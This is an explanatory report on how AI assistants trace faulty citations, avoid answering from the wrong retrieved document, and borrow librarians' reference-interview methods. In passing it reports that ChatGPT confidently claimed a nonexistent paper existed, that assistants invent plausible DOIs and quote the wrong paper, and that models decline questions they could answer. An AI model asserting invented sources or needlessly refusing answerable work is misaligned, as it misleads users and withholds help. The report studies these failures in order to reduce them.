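For example, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, found 16 conference papers that cite "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". The titles share ten words, so the overlap is 10/12, or 0.83, and the containment is 10/11, or 0.91. CiteAnchor would probably use a language model to decide, as it did for another pair of titles with an overlap of 0.80 and a containment of 1.

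Author lists need more care because many indexes store incomplete ones. When a mismatch appears only in an index that collects data from other sources, CiteAnchor looks for a record from arXiv or Crossref before treating the mismatch as a conflict. A different year or venue alone doesn't make a reference false, since a preprint and the published paper often differ in both. Fixed rules settled 80 percent of the test citations, and a majority vote over three language model answers settled the rest.

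If the reference turns out to be faulty, the program groups the records that describe the same work. A work counts as a possible source only if it meets four conditions:

- its title overlaps substantially with the title in the reference
- either the title or the authors match
- the record describes the work itself, and is not just an entry taken from other papers' reference lists
- the record has enough detail to identify the work

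If nothing qualifies, the program makes one more search. Let S be the set of distinct works that qualify. The rule for naming a source is then

answer = x, if S = {x}
answer = none, otherwise

The program names a source only when exactly one work qualifies. A conflicting detail doesn't disqualify that work, and the program replaces the wrong detail with the one in the retrieved record.

CiteAnchor applies this rule only to references where it has found an error. If a candidate matches the reference, CiteAnchor accepts the reference and stops looking. That is reasonable for a full citation, which seldom fits two works. But a request for "Turing's BBC broadcast about whether machines can think" would match whichever broadcast the search returned first. An assistant should therefore check for other matches even when the request contains no mistake.

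### What identifies a paper, a book or a web page

To test the program, Tong and colleagues also built a benchmark called CiteResolve. They took faulty references that people had found in real papers and decided by hand whether each one could be traced to a single work. Their criteria depend on the kind of source.

| Source | Evidence that identifies it | Differences that don't rule it out |
|---|---|---|
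| Paper | A nearly exact title, or a title close in meaning plus an identifier that leads to the paper | A wrong author list or a different year |
| Book | Both the title and the authors | A minor difference in the publisher's name |
| Web page | The address in the reference, checked against the page's title and any named author or organisation | The lack of a named author |

The stricter rule for books makes sense, because many textbooks share a title such as "Linear Algebra" and only the author tells them apart.

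The rule for papers depends heavily on the title, so it will miss some papers that a person could identify. Xu and colleagues describe a reference to "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Kenny and Keane, at a 2019 artificial intelligence conference. After a long manual search, they found a paper by the same authors at the same conference called "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning", followed by a subtitle. The reference contains no identifier, so it would be unrecoverable under CiteResolve's criteria. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) reports similar cases, with the right authors, journal, volume and pages but a very different title. The investigators contacted some of the researchers who had cited these works and found that the cause was often technical, such as a fault in reference-management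 software.

A retitled reprint causes the same difficulty, so CiteAnchor could never trace "Can a Machine Think?" to the *Mind* article. It also couldn't help someone who remembers the author and journal but not the title. An assistant should treat a matching title as only one of several ways to identify a paper.

### What CiteAnchor gains and gives up

Of the 423 faulty references in CiteResolve, 252 are recoverable. Among these, 73 percent have errors only in the authors, 13 percent in both the title and authors, and 3 percent only in the title. The rest have errors in publication or web page details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found 225 suspect references, and most of these also had a real publication's title with authors that didn't match it.

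Tong and colleagues compared three ways of using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna model: answering from memory, searching the web freely, and working inside CiteAnchor. Nobody told the model that the references were faulty, so it also had to detect that.

| Method | Proposed a source, of 252 recoverable | Proposals that were correct | Correctly withheld a source, of 171 unrecoverable | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
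| Memory only | 23.0% | 36.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% |
| Web search | 85.3% | 90.2% | 31.0% | 58.4% |
| CiteAnchor | 65.9% | 95.2% | 92.4% | 74.7% |

Web search recovered 194 correct sources and correctly withheld an answer 53 times. CiteAnchor recovered 158 correct sources and correctly withheld an answer 158 times, which is 36 fewer sources and 105 more correct refusals than web search.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the requests. About 60 percent of the references in CiteResolve are recoverable. If each method kept the same success rates, web search would do better overall if more than about 81 percent were recoverable, and the share may well be higher than that among requests from people who have read the document. But this comparison counts a missed source and a false one as equally bad. If a false identification harms the person more, the case for caution is stronger.

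However, CiteAnchor proposed sources less often partly because it missed errors, not only because it was cautious. The references came from an earlier benchmark, CiteAudit, and CiteAnchor accepted 89 of that benchmark's 467 faulty references as correct. It must therefore have missed the errors in at least 32 of the 86 recoverable references for which it proposed no source. Web search did poorly on unrecoverable references because it sometimes proposed a source without good grounds and sometimes accepted the faulty reference as it stood.

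The comparison also slightly favours CiteAnchor, because the same team wrote the benchmark's criteria and the program's rules, which are much alike. The web search instructions said only to withhold a source if no unique one could be identified. However, the team didn't use CiteAnchor to label the references, and two people working separately agreed on 415 of the 423 labels.

With a smaller model, OpenResearcher-30B-A3B, web search succeeded on 5.4 percent of references, compared with 70.7 percent for CiteAnchor. That low rate understates how well the model found papers. It proposed a source for 156 recoverable references and found the right work for 129 of them, but 70 of its proposals copied the wrong author list from the reference, which Tong and colleagues count as a failure. CiteAnchor avoids this mistake by taking every corrected detail from the retrieved record, and any assistant can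 do the same.

Tong and colleagues then removed parts of CiteAnchor to see which ones mattered. When GPT-5.6 Luna had the same records but made the whole decision in one step, overall success fell from 74.7 to 59.3 percent, about the same as for web search. So most of CiteAnchor's advantage came from how it used the evidence, though the test doesn't separate the effect of the field checks from the effect of splitting the decision in two. Using the same rules for papers, books and web pages reduced success to 66.9 percent.

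Removing the bibliographic indexes lowered success the most, to 53.2 percent, while removing Google and Google Scholar lowered it only to 72.6 percent. The search engines were more useful for noticing errors. Without them, the program's F1 score for detecting faulty references, which combines how many it catches with how many of its warnings are right, fell from 0.841 to 0.734. An assistant with only a general search engine lacks bibliographic indexes, the tool that matters most for naming a source.

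These results are mainly about papers, which make up 388 of the 423 references. Another 31 are web resources. Only 4 are books, which is too few to show whether the stricter rule for books works.

### A real paper with invented authors

*ATOM3D* (2020) is a real paper about machine learning on the three-dimensional structure of molecules. One reference in CiteResolve gives its title correctly but lists ten authors, seven of whom aren't among the paper's thirteen. It also gives the year as 2021 and the venue as the NeurIPS conference, whereas the record CiteAnchor found is a 2020 preprint.

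GPT-5.6 Luna accepted the reference both from memory and with web search, wrongly reporting that the authors matched. The CiteAudit checker detected the author mismatch but attributed it to shortened or differing records. CiteAnchor marked the title as a match and the authors as a conflict, so it reported the reference as faulty and named *ATOM3D* as the source.

Zhao, Tang and Qian's formula would give this reference a score between 0.7 and 0.8 against the preprint, which falls in their Unresolved range. Yet there is little doubt that the reference is to this paper, because the title identifies it, or that the author list is wrong. The score is middling because the formula averages strong evidence of identity with strong evidence of an error.

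### A fabricated survey that appears on the web

CiteResolve also includes a reference to "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models", by Chen Zhu and others, with an arXiv number from 2023. That number belongs to *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which people used search tools to choose between cars. No bibliographic record has the survey's title, although some web pages repeat the reference.

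The other three methods accepted the reference, and CiteAudit cited a web page in its explanation that reproduced the title and authors. CiteAnchor rejected the number because it led to a different paper, and didn't count the web pages because they only repeated the reference. It reported the reference as faulty and named no source.

Such mismatches are common in CiteResolve. Among its unrecoverable references, 39 have an arXiv number. Of those numbers, 35 lead to a real paper, but none of the papers has the title in the reference.

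### Why repetition doesn't show that a document exists

False references spread because people copy them. *The mystery of the phantom reference* reports that Elsevier's instructions for authors included a sample reference to a nonexistent publication, which had attracted 398 citations in the Web of Science index by October 2017. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes asking the free version of ChatGPT to find a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. ChatGPT responded confidently that the paper existed, but the page it offered as proof was a page from another journal that cited the paper.

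When Google Scholar finds a reference it can't match to a document, it may create an entry from the reference alone, marked as a citation, with no abstract and usually no link to a text. Han, Manoharan and colleagues warn in *When Citations Lead Nowhere* that someone who searches for the title may take such an entry as confirmation that the paper exists. Even a high citation count is weak evidence, since Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Google Scholar is manipulatable* that they bought 50 citations for an author they had made up.

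In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted repeated citations as evidence. They checked 111 million references and counted one as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers consistently citing a work with that title. This rule suits their purpose, because they wanted a cautious estimate of how many references are invented, and many real but obscure works appear in indexes only as citations. The rule is much riskier when an assistant is answering a single request. The same study found that entries with no real publication behind them had become much more common in Google Scholar since 2024.

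Pages that may have copied from one another, like the two university copies of Turing's paper, count as one source of evidence. An assistant should give more weight to a publisher's page, a DOI record with the same title, the contents list of the journal issue or a detailed review.

Repetition doesn't show that a reference is false either. The wrong title for AugMix has 220 citations in Google Scholar, but the paper itself is real. Xu and colleagues also describe a reference to a paper on detecting malicious hardware that appears only in citation entries, with a volume and page number that don't fit the journal. They count it as a ghost reference but suggest that such references may sometimes point to internal or restricted papers. An assistant asked for that paper couldn't name a source or rule one out.

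### When to list several candidates

CiteAnchor returns "none" both when no work qualifies and when several do. That is adequate for a reviewer checking a reference list, but someone looking for a document can use a list of two or three possibilities. When at least two different works remain plausible and nothing in the request separates them, the assistant should list them without selecting one. For Turing's BBC broadcast, it would list both programmes with their titles and dates, and the person may recognise the right one.

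Sometimes the details in a reference point to different works. Tong and colleagues give the example of a garbled title that resembles several real works, alongside author names that point to yet another. They label such a reference unrecoverable. An assistant can list the works and note which detail supports each.

The assistant should identify a source when the other candidates are weak matches. For example, if one candidate has the right title and author and another has only the right year, it should name the first. If the candidates are two versions of the same work, the assistant can name the work and mention both versions, unless the person needs a particular one and hasn't made clear which.

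Deciding whether the evidence points to one source depends on grouping the records correctly. CiteAnchor merges two records if their titles agree and they share an identifier or a first author. It would therefore treat a retitled reprint as a separate work, and an assistant using the same rule could offer the person a choice between two copies of one paper. The same rule could also merge two different pieces that one author published under the same title. Before offering a list, the assistant should open the candidates and compare their texts where it can.

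If no candidate qualifies, the request is unresolved. Tong and colleagues define "unrecoverable" by the available evidence and their own criteria, so the label doesn't mean that no such work exists. A reference that can't be traced today may become traceable when an index adds a record.

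## How retrieval systems lose track of which document they are reading

An assistant can identify the right document and still answer from the wrong one. Most RAG systems don't search whole documents. They split each document into short passages, or chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system turns the question into a vector q in the same way and ranks each chunk vector c by its cosine similarity to the question:

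similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

The language model then writes its answer from the k chunks with the highest scores. A document's title, author and date affect the ranking only if they appear in the chunk. A chunk from the middle of a paper rarely contains any of them, unless the conversion to text kept the page header.

### What a chunk leaves behind

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which someone asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The answer was in a chunk explaining that "the country" faces the Pacific Ocean, where 60 percent of the world's typhoons form. Because this chunk didn't name the Philippines, the search ranked it too low, and the system gave a vague answer about location, climate and topography. In another case, someone asked which year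 a company's corporate governance report came from. The search found chunks of the right report, but none gave its publication year, so the model offered the years of two events the report discusses.

These errors are common. Leung and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort 832 wrong answers by cause. It attributed 207 to chunks cut off from the context they needed and 229 to relevant chunks that the search missed. The counts are rough, because the classifier agreed with human annotators only 57.8 percent of the time about which stage had failed. When the team split documents at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the model, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534.

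Tables are especially likely to lose their dates when a retrieval system splits a document into chunks. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) examined a 780-page financial report and found that 28.9 percent of the chunks containing numbers had no fiscal-year heading, even with a splitting method designed for tables. An assistant can copy a figure correctly from one of these chunks and still assign it to the wrong year.

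People often identify a paper by a surname or a few words of the title, but chunks tend to lack this information. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested questions of this kind on sets of eleven papers. Five leading models refused to answer 24 to 40 percent of the answerable questions when using RAG, and 13 to 18 percent when given all eleven papers in full. Adding the title and abstract to each retrieved passage raised the scores of four of the five models, but none did as well as with the full papers. There were only 38 answerable questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

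### Document-level retrieval mismatch

Similarity search has particular trouble with documents that share most of their wording. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured the problem and named it document-level retrieval mismatch. It is the share of the retrieved chunks that come from a document other than the one containing the correct answer:

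mismatch = chunks from other documents ÷ k

If a search returns ten chunks and seven come from other contracts, the mismatch is 70 percent.

The team used LegalBench-RAG, a set of legal questions with known correct passages, covering general contracts, merger agreements, non-disclosure agreements and the privacy policies of mobile apps. A standard system with 500-character chunks did worst on the non-disclosure agreements, where over 95 percent of the chunks it retrieved from a pool of 362 documents came from the wrong document. Choosing chunks at random from 362 agreements of equal length would give 99.7 percent, so the search was only slightly better than chance at finding the right agreement.

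The measure can exaggerate the problem when documents are short. An agreement of 10,000 characters has only 20 chunks of 500 characters. If the system retrieves 64 chunks, the largest number the team tried, at least 44 must come from other documents, so even a perfect search would have a mismatch of 69 percent.

But the search's first result could also come from the wrong document. One question asked whether a non-disclosure agreement with a company called Evelozcity let the recipient independently develop similar information. The agreement has a clause exempting independently developed information, but the clause doesn't mention Evelozcity. The top result was the heading of a different agreement, with ROI Corporation.

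Choosing the wrong document can lead a retrieval system to make further mistakes. *HiKEY* (2026) describes searches involving several Wikipedia articles that mention "Apollo", in which the system settled on the wrong article and later chunks from that article reinforced the mistake.

Some systems find the right document much more often. In *AfriEconQA* (2026), a test on World Bank reports, the correct report supplied at least one of the top five chunks for 91.0 to 95.9 percent of questions, but the chunk with the answer was among those five for only 41.9 to 49.8 percent. Part of the difference from the legal results comes from how the two studies measure retrieval. A search that returns one chunk from the right report and four from others counts as a success in *AfriEconQA*, but as an 80 percent mismatch by the legal study's measure. World Bank reports probably also differ from one another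 more than standard contracts do.

### Putting the document's identity back

Reuter and colleagues address this by having a language model write a summary of about 150 characters for each document, then attaching it to the front of every chunk before indexing. The summary of the Evelozcity agreement named the company and the agreement's purpose, and with it the search returned the right clause first. Across the four datasets, the method roughly halved the mismatch, to an average of 19.3 percent, and it needs only one extra model call per document.

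More detailed summaries didn't help. Two legal experts designed a version that listed features such as the parties, the duration and the governing law. With these summaries, the search found the Evelozcity agreement, but the top chunk was the opening boilerplate. Adding a keyword search at the heaviest weighting lowered the mismatch rate from 19.3 to 18.2 percent, but the share of the correct text retrieved also fell, from 41.8 to 36.6 percent. The team measured only retrieval, so the study doesn't show how much the summaries improve the final answers.

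Catalogue details, like summaries, can help a retrieval system find the right document. *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yousuf, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 25 annual filings from five US technology companies, which reuse much of their wording from year to year, by adding details such as company, year and section to the front of each chunk. For the more detailed questions, this raised the share of searches with the right filing in the top five from 75.0 to 93.3 percent with one embedding model. With a second model, that share stayed at 95.0 percent, but the share of searches that found a passage supporting the answer rose from 33.3 to 58.3 percent. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports less mismatch on legal documents after adding metadata.

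A label makes the right document more likely to rank highly, while a filter removes the others. *FinVeriQA* (2026), a system for questions about company filings, stores each passage with its company, form type and filing number. It narrows the search to one company's latest filing before comparing any text. This works well when the person wants the latest filing, but it would exclude the right document if they asked about an older one. The assistant therefore has to set the filter based on the request.

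When a person asks for a particular document, the assistant should identify it and then search only that document, or read all of it if it fits in the context window. Searching the whole library makes sense for an open question, but when the person wants a specific document, the answer could come from a similar one instead.

### Supporting the answer and coming from the right document

Many systems check an answer for grounding, meaning that the retrieved text supports it. An assistant also has to check that the text comes from the requested document, as the Evelozcity case shows.

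Suppose another company's agreement contains the same clause about independent development, word for word. That clause supports the answer "yes", which may well be right, but a lawyer can't use one company's contract to show what another company agreed to. The opening paragraph of Evelozcity's agreement comes from the right document but doesn't address the question. A grounding check would catch that paragraph but could easily accept the other company's clause.

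The mismatch measure would count a chunk from Copeland's reprint as wrong if the test named the *Mind* article as the source, even where the two texts are identical. That is too strict unless the person needs the original's page numbers.

### A wrong DOI that leads to a real paper

*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes how an assistant can read the wrong paper without triggering any warning. Munin is an open-source research assistant that a laboratory can run on its own computers with its own collection of papers.

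An assistant can lose track of which paper it is reading when the tool that opens papers accepts only DOIs. The assistant must supply a DOI for every paper, and when it doesn't have the right one, it makes up a plausible one. If that DOI doesn't match any paper, the tool returns an error and the assistant can try again. If it belongs to another paper, the assistant opens that paper, quotes it accurately and answers the question from the wrong source.

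For example, a person might ask how Turing's 1950 paper deals with Gödel's theorem, and the DOI might lead to a later philosopher's article about the same argument. The assistant quotes the article accurately, the quotation supports the answer, and the DOI works, but the assistant has attributed the philosopher's view to Turing. Hardly anyone reading the system's log would recognise a wrong DOI, though they would notice a wrong title at once.

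Fischer and colleagues give this as a reason for their design but don't measure how often it happens. It probably isn't rare. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, about one in ten of the DOIs that models supplied was wrong, though some of the wrong ones may not have resolved at all. Most of the arXiv numbers in CiteResolve's unrecoverable references led to other papers.

### How Munin keeps track of a paper

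Munin's reading tool accepts a DOI, an arXiv number, a web address, an internal record number, or a title with or without authors and a year. A model that has only the title can therefore supply that instead of inventing a DOI.

The tool also records which type of reference it received. If the model supplies a DOI that appears neither in the person's message nor in any earlier search result, the system can log it as a possible invention. Any assistant could easily copy this check, but a wrong DOI will still pass if the person pasted it from a chatbot's answer or if it came from a faulty index record. The assistant should therefore also compare the title of the paper it opened with the title in the request.

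Faulty records are a real problem in private collections. When someone adds a PDF to Munin, a program extracts the paper's DOI and fetches the matching catalogue details. Sometimes it picks up a DOI from the paper's reference list instead, and the result is a chimeric record that combines the paper with a work it cites. To prevent this, Munin compares the title in the PDF with the title in the catalogue:

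title similarity = words in both titles ÷ distinct words in the two titles together

If the score is too low, Munin keeps the details from the PDF and flags the conflict for repair. Two unrelated papers will nearly always score too low, but Turing's 1936 paper and its correction score 0.82 and might pass.

An audit of the titles in Munin's collection flagged 22.4 percent of the records that members had uploaded. A manual review found that 30 to 40 percent of the flags were false alarms, so roughly 13 to 16 percent of those records have a wrong title. Outside sources have errors too, and the team stopped using one major scholarly database for repairs because it gave the wrong authors for 3 of 16 test records. Where Munin can't find a paper's authors, it marks them as unknown, because a model may interpret an empty field as "not applicable".

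Munin merges the records of a preprint and its published version by matching DOIs, arXiv numbers and titles, so it doesn't compare a paper with itself. The assistant still needs to keep track of which version it read.

Munin's longer research reports label each citation as full text, abstract or search snippet, depending on how much of the source the assistant read. Fischer and colleagues give the example of a report that cites 100 sources when the assistant read only the abstracts of 70. Without the labels, a reader couldn't tell which 30 the assistant had opened. The labels also help readers interpret a failed search, because an assistant that has read only an abstract can't conclude that the paper lacks a figure.

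### Five reasons for having no answer

A tool that returns only "found" or "not found" gives the same result for a paper that lacks the answer and one it couldn't open. Munin's reading tool distinguishes five outcomes, and the person needs to know something different in each case.

| Outcome | What happened | What to tell the person |
|---|---|---|
| Answer absent | The assistant read the document and didn't find the answer | Which document and version it read, how much of it, and that the answer wasn't there |
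| Text unreadable | The assistant found the document but couldn't extract the text, for instance from a scan | That the document exists but its contents remain unchecked, and that a readable copy would help |
| Several matches | The reference fits more than one document | The candidates and how they differ, with a request to choose |
| Outside the chosen collection | The document is in the library, but not in the part the person chose to search | Where the document is, with an offer to widen the search |
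| Unobtainable | The document isn't in the library and the assistant couldn't download it | Where the assistant looked, and that this doesn't show the document doesn't exist |

Only the first outcome is evidence about what the document contains. The other four describe obstacles that the person or the system's operator may be able to remove. In Munin, the assistant may not automatically take the top result when several documents match. When a person has restricted the search, Munin also counts the results in the whole library, so that nobody mistakes the effect of a filter for a gap in the literature.

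Munin treats "answer absent" as a definite negative, but that result is only as reliable as the system's reading of the paper. An early version summarised each passage before the model answered, and the summaries omitted numbers needed for many questions. The model correctly identified that the numbers were missing from its input and gave no answer, although the papers contained them. Accuracy rose from 49.7 to 86.4 percent when the team replaced the summaries with the full text.

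The codes also don't help when the assistant gives an answer it should have withheld. Munin requires the model to quote the exact sentence that supports its answer or to report that it found none. The model still misinterpreted a genuine sentence in about 9 percent of its positive answers.

### Checking the file that arrives

A correct reference can still lead to the wrong file, because a link may have changed or a repository may have attached the wrong PDF. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that helps peer reviewers check whether cited papers support the claims made about them. After downloading a PDF, the tool runs a "right-paper" check, which compares the file's embedded metadata and the title on its first page with the reference.

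The tool downloaded PDFs for 571 of 992 references. An audit by title confirmed that 93 percent of the downloads were the cited work. If that rate holds for all 571, about 40 files were wrong or unconfirmed, which is enough to justify opening every file before quoting it.

Checking only the title would reject Newman's retitled reprint and accept a review that has the same title as the book. It would probably also accept Copeland's chapter, which opens with his own introduction. An assistant should therefore also check the authors and the opening sentence, and find where the requested text begins.

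A file can have the right first page but lack the rest of the document. Reviewers who tried Ref Verifier reported that for some paywalled papers it retrieved only the pages the publisher shows for free. The tool then labelled claims "Not Supported" when it should have warned that it couldn't read the paper. An assistant could catch many such cases by comparing the length of the file with the page range in the catalogue. If an article runs from page 433 to page 460 and the PDF has three pages, the PDF is incomplete, and the assistant should record its reading depth as an excerpt.

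### Whether models notice that something is missing

A model could in principle catch many of these failures by checking whether the retrieved text answers the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., posted 2024, published 2025) introduced a classifier that judges whether retrieved text is enough to answer from. According to Fischer and colleagues, the paper found that models tended to answer even when the text was insufficient.

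Leung and colleagues give examples of this. One system had material about a company's activities in 2018 but nothing about fundraising. When asked how much the company raised that December, it replied that the company hadn't raised any money. Another system said a company's shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, apparently because the retrieved passages mentioned New York.

More recent results show models answering when they should decline, and also declining when they could answer correctly. Fischer and colleagues gave two versions of the Qwen model 199 biology questions, each with the five abstracts that a search ranked highest. The older version declined to answer 74.9 percent of the questions and the newer one 49.8 percent. Both often declined when the abstracts weren't enough, but the newer model still answered about 29 percent of all questions wrongly. Both also scored lower than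 they had with no retrieved text, because they stopped answering questions they could have answered from memory. Declining those questions is better for someone who wants to know what a particular paper contains, since an answer from memory doesn't come from reading the paper.

A refusal can also be scored as correct when retrieval has failed. In Banerjee and colleagues' test, 12 of the 50 questions had no answer in the paper. On those questions, a system that failed to find the right passages and refused to answer got the same credit as one that read the paper and found no answer. This is another reason to record why the assistant has no answer.

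Better reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Fischer and colleagues cite *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which found that training models to reason more made them about 24 percent worse at abstaining. They also cite a 2026 study of medical questions in which an explicit option to abstain helped far more than a larger model or a cleverer prompt. Similarly, in tests of Munin with the source papers removed, correct abstention rose from 20 to 67 percent after an upgrade that added explicit detection of missing papers.

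None of this protects against a clear, complete passage from the wrong document. *RefusalBench* (2025), for instance, tests whether models notice passages that have been altered to be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. The clause from another company's contract has none of these faults, so a model that sees only the clause has no sign that it comes from the wrong document. The system should give the model each passage's title, author, date and version, and require it to confirm that these details match the request before answering.

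## What reference librarians ask before and after a search

An assistant can find a document that matches the request perfectly and still not help, because people often ask for something other than what they need. Librarians handle this with the reference interview, a short conversation in which they find out what the person needs before searching and check afterwards whether the search helped.

### Four levels of need

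Most librarians learn the four levels of need that Taylor described in 1968 in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*. The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction that the person may be unable to put into words. The conscious need is a rambling mental description of the problem, and the formalized need is a clear statement of it. The compromised need is the question the person finally asks the library, changed to fit what they think its files can provide.

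Suppose a reader finds a book's account of Turing's predictions odd. After some thought, she realizes her question is what Turing expected machines to do by the end of the century. But the book has a footnote, so she types "Turing's 1956 article in *Mind*" instead.

Taylor observed that people who don't know the librarian well tend to open with the compromised need, even naming a particular publication. One request for a copy of *Aviation Week* grew into a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. The librarian's job is to work back towards the formalized need. Taylor thought the person's purpose was probably the most important thing to ask about, since people who can't define what they want can often explain why they want it.

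He based this on taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with librarians and information specialists, mostly about enquiries from engineers and scientists. He heard only the librarians' side and had no figures on how often a request differs from the need behind it, so his paper is better evidence of what experienced librarians do than of how often they need to do it.

In *Neutral questioning*, Dervin and Dewdney (1986) turned the idea into a technique. A neutral question asks about the person's situation, the gap in what they know, or the use they have in mind, without guessing at the answer. "What are you working on?" is neutral, unlike "Do you want the 1950 article?", to which someone who doesn't know that the article has two dates may well say no. An open question lets the person answer in their own words. In *Are We Getting Warmer?*, Radford and Connaway (2007) give the example "How are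 you hoping to use this information?" from a library's chat service.

A blunt "Why do you want it?" is meant to get much the same information, but according to *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*, "why" is ambiguous and can provoke unproductive or even hostile replies, presumably because it can sound like a demand for justification. The article recommends asking a neutral question or explaining the reason for asking. An assistant could write, "The page numbers differ between editions, so are you checking a citation or just reading?"

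RUSA, the American Library Association's reference division, publishes guidance on the whole exchange, currently the *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2023* (2023). The 2022 draft puts listening and inquiring before searching, and closure and follow-up after it. The advice in the 2004 edition includes rephrasing the request and asking the person to confirm it, finding out what they have already tried, explaining the search, and asking whether the answer was complete. The first committee looked for behaviour that went with a good impression of the librarian, as King University's *Reference Services* (2018) recounts, which isn't quite the same as behaviour that produces right answers.

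### How often library enquiries fail

From about 1971, researchers tested libraries by sending in people who posed as ordinary users and asked questions with known answers. *Voices from the Other Side* (Bidwell, 2007) reviews these unobtrusive tests. Staff answered correctly just over half the time, so consistently that librarians began to speak of a "55 percent rule". In a 1987 test at Auckland Public Library, staff answered 56 percent of questions correctly. At Brigham Young University, Benson, Butler and colleagues found that student assistants answered only 36 percent correctly.

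The well-known 55 percent figure is shaky. Bidwell reports several objections, including that short factual questions don't represent all enquiries and that some researchers chose questions that pre-tests had shown to be hard. Another study of this kind found 70 percent. In 2002, Saxton and Richardson examined more than 3,500 genuine enquiries in California and judged that over 90 percent of the answers were at least partly accurate or accurately referred the person elsewhere. But the librarians knew they were being studied, filled in the forms themselves, and left out 15 percent of encounters. The true rate for ordinary enquiries is probably between 55 and 90 percent.

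Patricia Dewdney and Catherine Ross instead measured whether people would go back to the same librarian. They had library students take a question that mattered to them to a library of their choice. After 59 of 100 visits between 1991 and 1993, the student said yes. One student who wanted to know about jet lag came away with books on flying a light aircraft. The librarian could probably have prevented this with one question about what the student had in mind.

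Staff often can't tell that an exchange has failed. Bidwell quotes a librarian who thought a session with a psychology student "went all right" because the student seemed capable of managing alone, but the student thought the librarian hadn't wanted to help. An assistant makes the same mistake if it takes silence or a "thanks" as proof that it found the right document.

### Negative closure

In a 1998 article, Ross and Dewdney used the term "negative closure" for the ways librarians end an exchange without giving a helpful answer. A librarian might warn that the topic is too obscure, suggest that the person should have looked elsewhere first, or persuade them to accept something easier to find. The librarian might also make an unmonitored referral, which means handing over a call number without checking whether the book is there or whether it answers the question. Dilevko found that people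 who tested government documents services across Canada complained about numerous unmonitored referrals and about staff who told them their questions were too difficult.

An assistant makes an unmonitored referral when it supplies a DOI it hasn't opened. When it delivers Turing's 1951 talk as if it were the 1950 paper, it persuades someone to accept an easier substitute, and the person may not know about the switch. Declaring that the document doesn't exist also ends the search, often wrongly.

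Librarians guard against this with a follow-up, such as "Come back if this doesn't answer your question." An assistant can make the invitation more useful by giving the person something to check: "The passage about the end of the century is in section 6. If that isn't the one you remember, tell me what you do remember." It should include this in its first answer because, unlike a librarian, it usually can't check back a few minutes later.

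### Four questions for a near-match

For a near-match, the reference interview reduces to four questions.

| Question | What the answer can change |
|---|---|
| Where did you see the reference? | A book's footnote can be traced; a chatbot's answer makes invented details more likely |
| Which details are you sure of? | How heavily a conflicting year, title or name should count |
| Will any version do? | Whether a reprint or preprint is enough |
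| What do you need it for? | Which version is suitable, and how costly a mistake would be |

Fris, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *SciToT*, looked at 51 public requests for help in finding a half-remembered scientific paper. Of these, 74.5 percent expressed doubt about some detail and 30.4 percent mentioned earlier searches, so the assistant should check the request for these clues before asking for them. Only 34.3 percent said when they had come across the paper, and 4.9 percent described the academic setting where they found it, so asking "Where did you see it?" will often bring out something new. The sample is small, and people who post on public forums have usually failed to find the paper themselves.

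People can also be wrong about details they are certain of. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (2026), which describes an annual test of search systems on such requests, lists false memories among their typical features. If someone is certain that Turing published the article in 1956, the assistant should give that year more weight but still consider the 1950 article.

The assistant rarely needs all four questions. It should search first, see how the candidates differ, and ask only the questions that would help it choose between them.

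Suppose a reader asks for Turing's 1956 article in *Mind*. The assistant replies, "I found a Turing article in *Mind* from October 1950, 'Computing Machinery and Intelligence'. A 1956 anthology reprinted it as 'Can a Machine Think?' Where did you see the 1956 reference?" She says she saw it in a footnote that cites page 2104. The article in *Mind* ends on page 460, but page 2104 falls within the essay's pages in the anthology. "Then the footnote probably mixes the two," the assistant writes. "Do you want to check the quotation on that page, or just read the article?" She wants to check the quotation, so she needs the anthology, and she also needs the *Mind* article to correct the footnote. If she had only wanted to read the essay, the link to the *Mind* article would have been enough.

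### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the probability that the best candidate is right, L the loss if the person uses the wrong document, and q the cost of a question, which is mainly the time it takes to read, think and reply. If the assistant goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks and the answer settles the matter, the loss is q. It should therefore ask when

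(1 − p)L > q

and an answer would settle the matter. The second condition is easy to forget. If the person can supply a useful answer only with probability s, and is as likely to do so whether the candidate is right or wrong, the question is worth asking when s(1 − p)L > q.

In the earlier scoring example, the 1950 article had a 76 percent chance of being the right one. Suppose asking a question takes 3 minutes. The reader on the train would lose 10 minutes if the article were wrong, so the expected loss from going ahead without asking is 0.24 × 10 = 2.4 minutes, and the assistant should hand over the article. The editor would lose 500 minutes, which makes the expected loss 120 minutes. The editor also has the footnote to hand and can answer, so the assistant should ask.

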